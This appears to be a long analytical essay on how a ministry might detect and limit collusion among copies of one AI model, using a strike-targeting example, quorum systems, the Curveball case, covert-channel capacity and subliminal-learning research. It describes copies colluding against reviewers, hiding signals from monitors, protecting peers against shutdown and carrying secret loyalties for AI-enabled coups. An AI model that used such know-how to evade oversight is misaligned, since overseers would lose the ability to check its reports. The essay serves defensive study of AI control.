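Idowu and colleagues try to adapt the tools that governments use against cartels to AI. Penalties carry over well to agents that are still learning. Idowu and colleagues cite a 2024 simulation by Chica and colleagues in which pricing programs learned to collude. When Chica's team built a penalty for above-average prices into the learning rule, collusion fell towards zero as the penalty grew.

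That penalty worked because it changed what the programs learned. A language model in a ministry usually doesn't learn from each session, so punishing one instance would have no effect on the next. Officials could have the developer retrain the model, but that would be more a repair than a deterrent. Idowu and colleagues also note that developers can copy or slightly alter a model at almost no cost. If a ministry bans one version, the developer could supply a nearly identical one under a new name, with no record of misconduct.

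Leniency programmes offer immunity to the first member of a cartel that confesses. The truck maker MAN told the European Commission about a price-fixing cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. In 2016 the Commission fined other members a total of €2.93 billion. The offer works because every member fears that another will confess first. A copy of an AI has no reason to confess before the others unless it cares which copy escapes punishment.

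Idowu and colleagues add that agents might file false reports, or take turns colluding and confessing to collect the reward. An instance might also have nothing to confess, if it has learned to let certain plans through without anything in it that corresponds to knowing about a plot.

Copies sometimes report wrongdoing without reward, as some of DeepMind's agents did. Economists usually design institutions on the assumption that supervisors are selfish, but a model trained to be honest might act less selfishly than they assume. A ministry that wants to benefit from honest copies should probably spend less on rewards for reporting and more on people who answer reports, whom DeepMind's agents did not have.

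Regulators rotate their staff partly because an inspector who spends years with one industry tends to adopt its outlook. Replacing one copy with another doesn't bring in a new outlook, since both have the same training, but it can remove a shared history. In the shutdown study, models did more to protect a peer when their past dealings with it had been good, so a reviewer with no record of past dealings with the drafter may be somewhat less lenient. Idowu and colleagues suggest rotating the model versions as well, which would help more if the versions differ in outlook.

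### What a state can do with copies but not with officials

A ministry can routinely have an AI instance judge the same case 300 times with no memory of earlier attempts, which is impossible with a human inspector. If 300 runs of one test case produce no concealment, the rate of concealment in that case is probably below 1% (with 95% confidence). That is far better evidence than a job interview provides, though a rate just under 1% could still mean nearly 100 concealed problems in 10,000 similar cases.

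The ministry can also change one detail and run the case again. Idowu and colleagues suggest replaying recorded episodes under different conditions, for example with part of the communication removed, to see whether the coordination persists. In the strike example, officials could give reviewers the same faulty plan 400 times, attributing it to a human planner half the time and to another AI instance the other half. If the reviewers flagged the plan 180 times when it was attributed to a human and only 140 times when it was attributed to an AI, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance, and officials would know that the plan's stated author affects the verdict. This test wouldn't work on a human inspector, who would notice the repetition by the second or third reading.

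Replays use real files, so they should look less like tests than invented cases do. But an instance might still notice that a case is old.

AI systems can also keep fuller records than officials do. Idowu and colleagues recommend logging every message, action and use of stored memory from the start, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened. But a few human auditors can't read millions of messages, and if they hand the logs to another copy, they are again relying on a copy that might collude with the others.

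When a test reveals a fault in a model, a state can withdraw every copy, whereas no government could dismiss all its inspectors at once. But the state may find it hard to do this quickly, because if one model fills the drafting, assessing and reviewing posts, withdrawing it would empty them all. The replacement also needs its own tests, since the old model's results are little guide to how the new one will behave.

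### Copies loyal to one leader

A person could deliberately give copies a shared aim. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power. They consider systems that surpass the best human experts at skills such as strategic planning, weapons development and cyber attack. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and leaders of advanced AI projects, and that established democracies are also at risk.

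*AI-enabled coups* observes that even dictators depend on other people. They need soldiers to use force and civil servants to carry out decisions, and a coup can collapse if enough of them refuse. If AI instances can do this work, one obedient model copied into every post might replace the thousands of willing subordinates a leader would otherwise need. A presidential guard would be a weak check on the army if both depended on that model, and a two-person rule would offer little protection if two of its copies held the keys. The plotters also wouldn't need to persuade hesitant officers that the coup had already succeeded.

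Davidson and colleagues worry that AI systems could be openly loyal to the head of an institution, or that someone could give them a secret loyalty that is hard to detect. They also worry that a few officials could gain exclusive access to the most capable systems.

If the leader assigned the roles, copies that openly serve the leader are doing what they were told, and a reviewer that checks plans against the leader's orders would have nothing to flag. Helping the leader is collusion only if the copies also have duties to the ministry or the constitution, so the reviewer's instructions need to specify whose interests it protects and where it can report a superior.

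The state's advantages over copies would also help a leader who plotted with them. A general who sounds out colleagues about a coup risks arrest each time. A leader who controlled a model could test its obedience in private as often as necessary and replace it if it refused. This may be the most important difference between plotting with officials and plotting with copies, because the danger of recruiting conspirators has protected governments even when their formal checks were weak.

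In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, one commenter argued that a leader who attempted such a coup would make it easier for misaligned AI to take power for itself. The leader would have to trust the AI to carry out the coup and couldn't easily use people to control it, since most people would oppose the plan. The commenter was disputing the idea that a human takeover would reduce the chance of an AI takeover as much as it would reduce the chance of no takeover.

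This seems right about the leader, who would face the same monitoring problem as the ministry with fewer people to help. That difficulty might deter a leader who doubted the model's loyalty, but it wouldn't deter one who had used the model for years without trouble and saw no reason to worry.

The *AI-enabled coups* discussion also raises a more hopeful interpretation. If AI systems seized a country on someone's orders and then handed that person power, they would at least have shown that they follow instructions. Developers might find that reassuring, but the country's citizens would still have lost their government.

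To reduce the risk, Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI developers enforce rules against misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties and share their most capable systems with several parties. They also want governments to adopt principles for their own use of AI and to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Using several providers would make it harder for one developer to plant a secret loyalty throughout a state, but it would offer less protection against a head of government who could demand the same terms from all of them.

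To refuse to help with a coup, a model has to recognise that an order is unlawful and disobey a superior. Officials who worry about collusion may be uneasy about a model that does either. An open refusal, like those of Claude Haiku 4.5 in the shutdown study, would at least let other officials see the order and decide who is right.

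## What can a monitor see when other copies supply its evidence?

An AI reviewer can refuse an unlawful order only if it knows what the order would do, and it usually learns this from documents that other instances wrote. If those documents all give the same false account, even an honest reviewer will approve an unlawful strike. To catch the error, the reviewer needs independent records or observations to check claims against, rather than better instructions.

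### From one image to a clean audit

Suppose copies of one model handle every step of the strike on the grain store, from the first image to the final audit.

| Step | What the instance reads | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor report | A thermal image of the building | Probably a weapons depot |
| Assessment | The sensor report and a log of lorries arriving at night | A depot in regular use |
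| Plan | The assessment | A strike at night, when few workers are there |
| Legal review | The assessment and the plan | A military target, with acceptable risk to civilians |
| Order | The plan and the legal review | Strike the depot that intelligence and legal staff have confirmed |
| Damage report | The order and an image of the rubble | Depot destroyed |
| Audit | All six documents | No discrepancies |

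Only the first instance looked at the building while it was standing. Its "probably" was missing from the next document, so nobody who relied on that document could tell that the first instance had been unsure. The legal reviewer had to decide whether the target was military and whether the expected harm to civilians was excessive. It may have reasoned correctly on both points, but the file it worked from didn't mention the farm workers who sleep in the store at harvest time.

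The damage report uses a new image, but it may not be an independent check. A second blast would seem to confirm that the building was a depot, though grain dust can also explode. If there was no second blast, an instance that already believes the building was a depot might conclude that the enemy had moved the weapons. The auditor then finds six documents in agreement, because the later ones took most of their facts from the earlier ones. The ministry may file the building as a confirmed depot and compare next month's images with it.

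Reid and colleagues use the term "cascading reliability failure" for the spread of one agent's mistakes through a network. They list the loss of information between agents as a separate problem, and the missing "probably" is an example of it. They warn that agents that are safe individually may not be safe as a group.

Repetition can also make a weak claim look strong. Suppose a depot and a grain store are equally likely at first, and one reading of the image makes a depot 70% likely. Three independent readings of that quality, all pointing to a depot, would raise the probability to about 93%. Three documents that repeat one reading leave it at 70%. A commander who sees three confident documents and doesn't know where they came from will probably treat them more like independent readings.

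An honest monitor can catch many problems from the file alone, such as coordinates that don't match or a conclusion that doesn't follow from the assessment, but not a falsehood that every document repeats. A plot that would otherwise need ten willing copies may therefore need only one, if that copy writes the report the other nine rely on.

### Twelve posts and one digest

A larger ministry might fill twelve posts with copies of one model. Three instances read satellite images, drone video and intercepted messages, and a fourth condenses their reports into a daily digest. One instance writes the assessment from the digest and another writes the plan. Three more check the plan for intelligence, legal and military problems. The last three write the order, report the damage and audit the file.

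The three reviewers have different instructions but only one source of evidence, because they all read the same digest, and the assessment and plan they also read both come from it. Adding more reviewers would not change this. The ministry holds three original records, but these help the reviewers only if they can open them.

Now suppose an ally sends a report directly to the reviewers, based on photographs from its own aircraft. The reviewers then have two sources. If a person visits the building, looks inside and reports sacks of grain, they have three. Such a visit may be impossible in enemy territory, though someone who was there recently might be able to describe the place.

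| What the reviewers can read | Evidence sources |
|---|---|
| The digest | 1 |
| The digest and an allied report from the ally's own photographs | 2 |
| The digest, that allied report and the inspector's report | 3 |
| The digest, an allied report from the ministry's own images, and the inspector's report | 2 |
| A new digest that summarises all of these | 1 |

The last row is easy to overlook. A ministry can pay for an inspection and receive an accurate report, then lose the report's value as a check by having the digest writer summarise it.

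Officials can use the number of sources to judge how many separate chances they have to discover a mistake, but not to decide which source is right. If the digest and the ally both describe a depot and the inspector describes a grain store, a vote would favour the depot by two to one, even though only the inspector has been inside.

### Sets that fail together

Computer scientists have a method for deciding when agreement is good evidence. In *Byzantine quorum systems*, Malkhi and Reiter (1998) study databases that keep the same data on many servers, some of which may fail in any way, including by giving false answers. The designers list the sets of servers that might fail together, and assume that all the faulty servers belong to one of those sets. Servers might be in the same set because they are near each other, are run by one organisation, or use identical hardware and software. Malkhi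 and Reiter call the list a fail-prone system.

A reader of the database accepts an answer only if no single listed set contains all the servers that gave it. Since one listed set contains all the faulty servers, at least one server that gave an accepted answer must be sound.

Counting votes is a special case of this rule, in which any group of servers up to a certain size might fail together. If at most two servers can be faulty, three matching answers must include a sound one. Three reviewers who read the same digest and agree would pass that test, but a false digest can mislead all three, so it is wrong to assume that at most two can be faulty.

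The rule also works whatever the cause of the failure. Copies might go wrong because of a shared blind spot, a false digest or a secret pact, and the ministry would treat their agreement the same way in each case. This helps a commander who can't tell those causes apart.

A simple list for the twelve-post ministry has three sets: all the AI posts, the ally and the inspector. If the ally's report came from the same base model as the AI posts, the ally belongs in the first set, leaving two sets. The table shows whose agreement would be enough to accept that the building is a depot.

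| Who says it is a depot | Number | If the ally used its own analysts | If the ally used the same base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve AI posts | 12 | Not enough | Not enough |
| Three reviewers and the ally | 4 | Enough | Not enough |
| Three reviewers and the inspector | 4 | Enough | Enough |
| The ally and the inspector | 2 | Enough | Enough |

Two people with separate evidence can therefore justify a conclusion that twelve copies can't. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) found that, for AI monitors, independent evidence sources mattered more than the number of approvals.

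A ministry also needs to keep working when one set fails. If the ally has its own analysts and the shared model breaks down, the ally and the inspector can still confirm a target. If the ally used the same model, only the inspector is left, and the rule requires more than one person's word. Malkhi and Reiter likewise require that enough sound servers remain to answer, whichever listed set fails. Their databases need a wider margin than the ministry, partly because a sound server may hold out-of-date data. If any f servers might fail, each database needs more than 4f servers.

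The weak point is the list. An enemy could build a fake depot that looks real from both the ministry's satellite and the ally's aircraft. If the list puts the two in separate sets, their agreement will wrongly count as enough. Officials who worry about decoys should put every source that views the depot from above in one set, even if different countries own the cameras and different people interpret the pictures. I doubt any ministry could write a complete list at the first attempt, but even a rough one would show that the three reviewers belong in the same set.

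Malkhi and Reiter also describe data that readers can verify for themselves, such as a digitally signed record. A faulty server can withhold a signed record but can't change it without someone noticing. A ministry could have each camera sign and number its images. If the digest writer then left an image out, a reviewer would see the gap in the numbers. But the signature only proves that the image came from the camera. Someone still has to open it and recognise a grain store, and a copy of the instance that misread it the first time is a poor choice because it may make the same mistake.

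Malkhi and Reiter note that another version of their system gives away less information that could guide an attack, because the people reading the data don't need to know the list. The ministry has a similar reason not to tell its AI instances which reports officials consider independent.

### Curveball

American intelligence agencies made a version of the digest mistake before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with only human sources and analysts. In October 2002 they declared with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons. They based much of their case on reports, attributed to several sources, that Iraq was making the weapons in mobile laboratories. A presidential commission that investigated the failure concluded in 2005 that the agencies had relied almost entirely on one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball.

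Curveball had supplied about 100 reports on the laboratories. Three other sources had supplied one each, so four sources appeared to agree. But American officials had already judged one of the three to be a fabricator, and another took back his statement a year after the estimate.

Several offices handled Curveball's reports, and each left some of the checking to others. A foreign intelligence service interviewed him and told the Americans that he would refuse to speak to them. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) circulated his reports without trying to verify him, because the office responsible saw itself as a conduit and thought validation was the analysts' job. The analysts could judge whether his story was consistent and technically plausible, but they could not tell from the reports alone whether he had been where he said he was.

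Some CIA officers doubted Curveball. At a heated meeting in December 2002, one argued that the supposed corroboration showed only that Curveball had been to a certain place, and that he could have found some of his details in public sources. A weapons analyst replied that Curveball's reports were detailed, accurate and supported by another source, and the analyst's view prevailed. The doubts became milder as officials wrote them down and passed them up, and the commission found no evidence that the CIA's leaders told Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, about them before he used Curveball's claims at the United Nations in February 2003.

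The analysts also had a real second source, satellite images, which showed a wall across the path he said the mobile laboratories used. They set this aside and speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary structure to deceive satellites. A second source therefore helps little if its readers have already decided that contrary evidence must be a trick. A ministry could reduce this risk by having its reviewers write down, before they open the inspector's report, what finding would make them reject the plan.

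After the invasion, troops found two trailers that the CIA took for the mobile laboratories. Officials showed Curveball photographs of them, and he pointed out components like those he had described. In effect, officials were relying on Curveball to confirm the evidence that was supposed to confirm his story. Investigators later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen. The damage report in the strike example has the same flaw, because the instance that examines the rubble starts from the claim it should be testing.

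Evidence that didn't come from Curveball finally exposed him. He had described an accident that killed twelve workers in 1998, but his family and his travel records placed him outside Iraq at the time. When the CIA interviewed him in March 2004, he couldn't explain the wall. The agency then withdrew all his reports.

Curveball is only a partial parallel, because he was a person deceiving the agencies from outside. The analysts and officers who handled his reports were different people in rival organisations, and several of them objected. If copies of one model held all of those posts, a ministry might get less disagreement.

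### When more checkers make things worse

Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warns that adding another check after one fails can backfire. He argued that putting more guards at American nuclear sites, as was proposed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, could increase the risks the guards were meant to reduce.

*With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) summarises Sagan's three reasons and adds examples. The extra parts may share a cause of failure, as when an accident destroyed the part of a DC-10 airliner's fuselage that all its backup hydraulic lines ran through. People may also shirk when they know others are checking the same thing. NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down, even though more than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. Norman suspects that having so many reviewers was part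 of the problem. Finally, people may take more risks because they feel protected, as when drivers with seat belts go faster.

The three AI reviewers all rely on the same digest, so one error in it could mislead all of them. Shirking may be easier to prevent in AI than in people, because a ministry can start each reviewer in a new session and not mention the others. It is harder to protect the commander from false confidence. A commander who would have studied one doubtful review might sign after a glance at three clean ones. The extra reviewers would then have made the decision worse, even if they made no new mistakes.

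Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replies that Sagan warns that adding guards can reduce security but doesn't show that it does so in practice. The result depends on how strongly each new guard weakens the others, and Bunn knew of no public data on that. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn compares this with milder versions where each addition cuts everyone's effectiveness by 15% or 5% of its current level. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds, if they otherwise act independently.

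| Guards | Each addition takes off 15 points | Each addition takes off 15% | Each addition takes off 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

In the first version, the best number of guards is two, and six are useless. In the last version, a sixth guard adds almost nothing but does no harm. Bunn finds the first version less plausible because many sites around the world use large guard forces.

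He also gives two reasons why a larger force might be better. It can keep at least two people at every critical point, and one traitor matters less among 20 guards than among five. The second reason doesn't apply to copies, because whatever turned one instance against the ministry may have turned the others too.

Bunn suggests using mock attacks to test how a force's size affects its performance, though he concedes that the defenders know these are tests. A ministry could similarly plant reports it knows to be false and vary the number of AI reviewers. It should also record how long the commander spends on each file, since extra reviews may change the commander's behaviour more than the reviewers'.

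### How much should people check?

Spot checks by people can break the chain if the checkers go back to the original images or visit the site. How often this works depends on how many false reports a scheme needs. If people check a share q of reports at random, and a scheme needs five false ones, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − q)⁵

The chance is 4.9% at 1% and 67% at 20%. Both figures assume that the checker recognises every false report it examines. The last column below assumes that it misses half of them.

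| Share checked | Scheme needs one false report | Scheme needs five | Scheme needs five, checker misses half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 12% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 41% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | 76% |

The figures in the last column are too high if the same gap in the checker's knowledge affects all five reports. Suppose the checker has a 50% chance of being able to recognise all five and otherwise can recognise none. Checking 20% of reports then catches the scheme only 34% of the time, and checking all of them catches it only half the time.

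Expertise in the general subject may not be enough. Before the Iraq war, the Pentagon's specialists in conventional weapons judged that aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to buy were very unlikely to be for rockets. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions as the tubes in a rocket Iraq had already made, but the two main analysts said they didn't know the rocket's dimensions. Their mistake helped support the claim that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

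Other fakes are easy to spot once someone looks. International inspectors quickly recognised that documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries. One document mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. From early October 2002, American agencies could have examined the documents, but they did not do so for months.

The digest makes a scheme harder to catch. Without it, a scheme might need five false documents: an image report, a message summary and three others that agree with them. Checking 20% of reports at random would have a 67% chance of catching at least one. If all later posts rely on the digest, one false digest may be enough, and the same check would have a 20% chance of catching it.

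Officials should check a document more often when many others depend on it. Suppose a ministry produces 1,000 reports a day, and ten of them are digests that many other reports rely on. Checking 200 reports at random, at 15 minutes each, would take 50 hours. Comparing all ten digests with their original records might take only 20 hours, at two hours each, and a competent checker would find a false digest on the day it appeared. Officials should still check some other reports at random, because colluding copies could avoid the digests once they learned that digests get extra attention.

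People, or a simple lottery program, should choose which reports to check, and the instances shouldn't learn the choice in advance. The checks also have to be practical. Norman observes that the most dedicated workers will defeat a security measure that stops them from working, for example by propping open a locked door. An analyst with 30 checks to finish before a deadline may start signing them without opening the images.

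A check that catches the fourth of five false reports counts as a success in the table, even if the ministry acted on the first three, so none of these percentages is the chance of stopping the first harmful act. For a strike that can't be undone, the check on its main evidence has to come before the order.

### Secrecy and speed

Secrecy keeps out many people who could provide other evidence. A farmer who has delivered grain to the building can't read the plan, and an ally may not be allowed to know the target. Even inside the ministry, the rules that protect the satellite images from spies also keep them from reviewers without clearance. Those reviewers have to rely on the digest and can't check it against the images to correct its errors.

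The same rules make it harder for copies to act together, so opening all the files to every instance would add sources of evidence but remove the separation between copies. It might be better to let one reviewer open the original images and another the original messages, and have both report to a person.

Secrecy can also hide that two reports have the same origin. CIA analysts who worked on Curveball knew of problems with his behaviour, but the agency didn't share that information with analysts elsewhere. A ministry could give every original source a code number and attach it to each report that uses the source. A reviewer who saw the same number on three reports would know they came from one source, without learning its identity. People outside the chain should assign the numbers, since a copy that controlled them could make one source look like three.

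Time pressure reduces the number of sources more directly. If the ministry must decide in ten minutes, it may have only the digest, because an allied report might take a day and an inspection a week. When a missile is incoming, waiting could be more dangerous than relying on one source, and officials may have to accept that. But a suspected depot will probably still be there next week, so officials who treat it as equally urgent give up the allied report and the inspection unnecessarily.

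Deadlines can also become an excuse for not checking. On 24 January 2003, the CIA asked for transcripts of Curveball's interviews within three days, and at the deadline its officers abroad were still trying to get them. Powell spoke on 5 February. The Americans had been receiving Curveball's reports for three years, so they had time to check them earlier. A ministry with AI systems can likewise do much of its checking in advance. In quiet periods, people could confirm what is in the most important buildings on its target list, so that the digest isn't the only source when a crisis begins.

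### Removing a suspect model

If the ministry does catch a false report, it has to decide whether to keep using the model. Withdrawing it would empty all twelve posts and, if the state also relied on the model for air defence, could leave the country exposed to air attack.

The more the state depends on a model, the stronger the evidence it needs before removing it. Suppose that leaving a compromised model in service would do harm worth 1,000, and that several weeks without any model would do harm worth 20. If removal prevents all of the first harm, the ministry should remove the model once it thinks there is more than a 2% chance that the model is compromised (20 divided by 1,000). If the same model also runs the air-defence warnings, so that removing it would do harm worth 300, the threshold rises to 30%. The shared digest makes it harder to get evidence that strong.

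An enemy could exploit this dependence without tampering with the model. It could plant false evidence of a secret fault, which might persuade officials to switch off their own defences. Officials who know about this trick may dismiss a real warning as enemy deception, much as the analysts dismissed the wall.

The ministry can make removal less disruptive by preparing before it has any suspicions. It can practise having people take over the reviewing posts first, since a slow review does less damage than a gap in air defence. For the posts that can't stop, it can keep a replacement ready from outside the same listed set, since a model from within the set may share the fault that forced the removal. A long transition is a poor substitute for this preparation. The six months that American agencies had to remove Claude might suit a contract dispute, but would be far too long if officials thought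 a model was falsifying targets.

The model's reports also remain in use after the model is removed. In May 2002 the DIA issued a notice that one of the sources who seemed to support Curveball was a fabricator, but it didn't withdraw his report. Analysts were using the report again by July, and it helped to support the October estimate. A ministry that removes a model would have to find the digests the model wrote and recheck every assessment that relied on them, or the new model would start with the old one's mistakes in its evidence.

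## Do noise and paraphrasing stop copies from signalling to each other?

Before removing AI instances that it suspects of signalling to each other, a ministry can add noise to their messages, which is a form of signal jamming, or paraphrase the messages. Both measures reduce what copies could tell each other in secret. But noise rules out secret signalling only if it destroys the signal completely, and it is hard to measure how much of a signal survives paraphrasing.

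### How much gets through the noise?

Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) treats communication as reproducing at one point a message chosen at another, with noise possible in between. It gives every noisy channel a capacity, the most information the channel can carry reliably when the sender spreads a long message over many signals.

The unit is the bit, the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Suppose that one instance can send another a hidden one-bit signal, and that officials flip each signal at random with probability p, so that a yes sometimes arrives as a no. The capacity in bits per signal is

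1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If officials flip 40% of the signals, each one carries about 0.03 bits, and the copies need at least 34 signals to convey one bit. Capacity reaches zero only at 50%, where the signal received is unrelated to the signal sent. Flipping more than half is counterproductive because the signals begin to carry information again. If officials flipped every signal, the receiver could recover the message by reversing each one.

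The table assumes 1,000 signals a day, or one for each report in a ministry that produces 1,000 reports a day.

| Signals flipped | Bits per signal | Bits per day | Bits per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1,000 | 365,000 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 531 | 194,000 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 189 | 69,000 |
| 40% | 0.029 | 29 | 10,600 |
| 49% | 0.0003 | 0.3 | 105 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Copies could still exchange up to 29 bits a day through noise that flips 40% of the bits they send, even though it destroys 97% of the information in each signal. How much that matters depends on what they need to communicate. A reviewer that wants to know which plans to let through needs about one bit per plan. If the noise flipped 49% of the bits, up to 105 bits a year would still get through, just enough for two plans a week.

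The messages might arrive too late, however. At that noise level, each bit takes at least three and a half days to send, and reliable messages take longer because the sender has to spread them over many signals. The same noise could therefore protect against collusion in a staff that works together for a week, but not in one that works together for years.

These figures are upper limits, and they don't show that copies have a code or would use one. But the limits depend on how many signals each report could carry, which officials don't know. If each report could carry ten, every figure in the last two columns should be multiplied by ten.

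To reach 50%, officials have to replace some feature of a message with a random one, which discards the original feature. They can do this with anything the reader doesn't need, but not with the recommendation. An assessor tells the reviewer something by calling a building a depot, and randomising that assessment would make it useless to the ministry.

### Tolerable leaks

The US Defense Department faced a similar problem in the 1980s with computers that held secrets at several levels of classification. Programs on these machines could sometimes break the security rules by passing information to each other through hidden channels. Engineers couldn't close all of these channels, because some were basic to how the machines worked, and slowing them down tended to slow honest users too. The department's security criteria therefore included guidance on what rate of leakage was acceptable.

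They considered a leak rate above 100 bits per second high, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed and it seemed wrong to call a machine secure if secrets could leave it as fast as its normal output. They considered a rate below one bit per second acceptable in most settings. Where possible, designers also had to provide a way to audit any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds.

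One bit per second comes to 86,400 bits a day, or about 1,800 words of ordinary text. That is slow for copying a large set of files, but it would be very fast for telling a reviewer which plans to pass. If a ministry reviews ten plans a week, colluding copies need about ten bits a week, and the old limit would allow them about 600,000.

A ministry therefore shouldn't borrow the American numbers, which suited the leaking of files. The method seems worth borrowing, which is to accept that some leakage will remain and decide how much is tolerable for each kind of work. A few bits a day might do no harm in requests for office furniture, but even one bit at the wrong moment could be too much in strike plans. Officials should therefore rely on noise only for features they can randomise completely.

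The auditing would also have to be faster. Rules for American defence contractors at the time required a security supervisor to review a computer's logs at least once a week. Weekly checks might catch a spy who copied files for months, but an AI reviewer could approve a bad plan in an afternoon, between checks.

Engineers in the 1980s could study a particular machine and estimate the speed of each covert channel they found. But ordinary language gives a writer so many choices that officials could hardly list them all, let alone measure each one. Paraphrasing is attractive because officials can use it without listing those choices first.

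### What does a paraphrase remove?

Paraphrasing the assessor's report before the reviewer sees it removes anything the assessor conveyed only through its choice and order of words. The paraphrase has to keep the facts, the numbers and the degree of certainty. If the assessor openly asks the reviewer to let a plan through, a faithful paraphrase will pass on the request, but an official who reads the log can see it too.

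If the new wording depended only on the report's meaning, no signal in the old wording could survive. This is equivalent to flipping signals half the time. But paraphrasers work from the original text, and the easiest way to keep its meaning is to keep some of its words and most of its order. A light paraphrase may therefore be closer to flipping signals 40% of the time, although nobody can tell the percentage from the text.

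The choice of paraphraser matters at least as much as the amount of rewording. A copy of the assessor is fast and understands the material, but it brings back the original problem, because the ministry would have to trust it not to keep a signal or add one of its own. People avoid that problem, but rewording 1,000 reports a day at ten minutes each would take about 21 of them working eight-hour days. A simple program can swap words from a list but can't recast an argument. A different model might be a reasonable compromise, if it really differs from the assessor.

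A ministry could test whether wording affects its AI reviewers. It could collect faulty plans, some written by AI instances and some by human planners, and show reviewers each plan in its original form and in a paraphrase by a person. If reviewers flagged many more of the AI plans when paraphrased, but no more of the human ones, the AI's wording was probably influencing them. The wording might contain a signal, or only a familiar style that copies find persuasive, and either would be a reason to keep paraphrasing. Finding no difference would be reassuring about those plans, but the copies might behave differently with others.

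### Why wartime clerks reworded telegrams

American officials paraphrased messages long before they had computers. In *The Secretary of State to Ambassador Rockhill* (1909), a telegram that survives in print as a paraphrase, the State Department told its ambassador to give the Russian foreign office a paraphrase of a memorandum, omitting the mention of a secret edict.

The War Department's *Elementary Military Cryptography* (1943), a text for Army correspondence courses, forbade clerks to send one message in two different codes or keys, because the enemy would be sure to notice and could use the match to break them. If a clerk couldn't avoid repeating a message in another code, he had to paraphrase it first by moving sentences and clauses around, using synonyms and replacing repeated names with pronouns. Cutting words was better than adding them, since an expert could remove the padding and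 recover almost the original text. Clerks also had to paraphrase secret messages carefully before releasing their contents to the public.

A British form, reproduced on Alec Muffett's blog, required officials to paraphrase a secret message before showing it to anyone outside the British or Allied governments. The purpose of paraphrasing was to protect the code. The form exempted messages sent with a one-time pad, a cipher that stays secure even if the enemy knows what one of the messages said. This exemption would have made no sense if the aim had been to stop hidden signals between a sender and a reader, because a one-time pad does not prevent them.

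In wartime, the sender and the reader were on the same side against an outside enemy, so a sender could safely reword his own telegram. In the ministry, the sender and the reader are themselves suspected of colluding, and an assessor that reworded its own report could put any signal back in. The wartime practice shows that large organisations can paraphrase routinely, but it provides no evidence that paraphrasing stops a writer from signalling to a reader.

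### Traits that survive rewording

Research on model training gives some indication of what can survive noise and paraphrasing. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another through data unrelated to the trait. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers, then trained a "student" model on the numbers. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, report that the student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than a copy not trained on the numbers, even after Cloud's team had filtered out references to the trait. Teachers with broadly harmful tendencies passed those on in the same way.

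Gisler and colleagues tested whether this also happens with paraphrases. They used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, as both teacher and student. They told the teacher to love a certain animal and asked it to reword sentences about other subjects, such as microscopes. A second model discarded any paraphrase that strayed from the original meaning. They trained students on the remaining paraphrases and, as a control, trained other students on paraphrases from a teacher with no favourite animal. For dolphins and eagles, they also ran a version in which the original sentences insulted the animal. The table gives the rise in the students' preference for the animal, in percentage points, compared with the control.

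| Animal | Sentences on other subjects | Sentences insulting the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 | 18.1 |
| Eagle | 11.1 | 12.8 |
| Owl | 3.6 (could be chance) | Not tested |
| Elephant | 2.6 | Not tested |
| Wolf | 2.1 | Not tested |

A student could thus learn to prefer dolphins from thousands of sentences that criticised them. The biased model in this experiment was the paraphraser, so the result shows that a paraphraser can leave traces of its own outlook in text even when it keeps the meaning. That is a good reason not to give the job to a copy of the assessor. The experiment didn't test whether a ministry could use a neutral paraphraser to remove the traces that a biased writer left.

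*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found the effect in paraphrases too and offers an explanation. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and a student trained on the teacher's output learns roughly the same shift. Cancelling the shift while the teacher was writing removed nearly all of the effect. Models represent ideas differently, so a shift that means "cats" in one may mean nothing in another. This fits with *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), which notes that the effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model, as they do in a ministry that fills its posts with copies.

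Other results suggest that the effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied it in models whose weights are public. LoRA saves computation by training a small add-on to a model and leaving the original weights unchanged. The effect was strong for some sizes of add-on, weak for smaller and larger ones, and absent when they retrained the whole model. It also depended on context. In one test, students trained and questioned under the same opening instruction named the wolf in 50% of answers. When the instruction was left out during questioning, the figure fell to 13%, close to the 9% for a model without the training. Gisler and colleagues cite a similar finding by Schrodi and colleagues, who saw less transmission when the student's task instructions paraphrased the teacher's.

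Blank and colleagues likewise found subliminal learning only with this cheaper kind of training. We can't tell whether that explains the dolphin result, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works. The finding should also reassure a ministry only a little, because the ministry might well choose the cheaper method to adapt a model to its own files.

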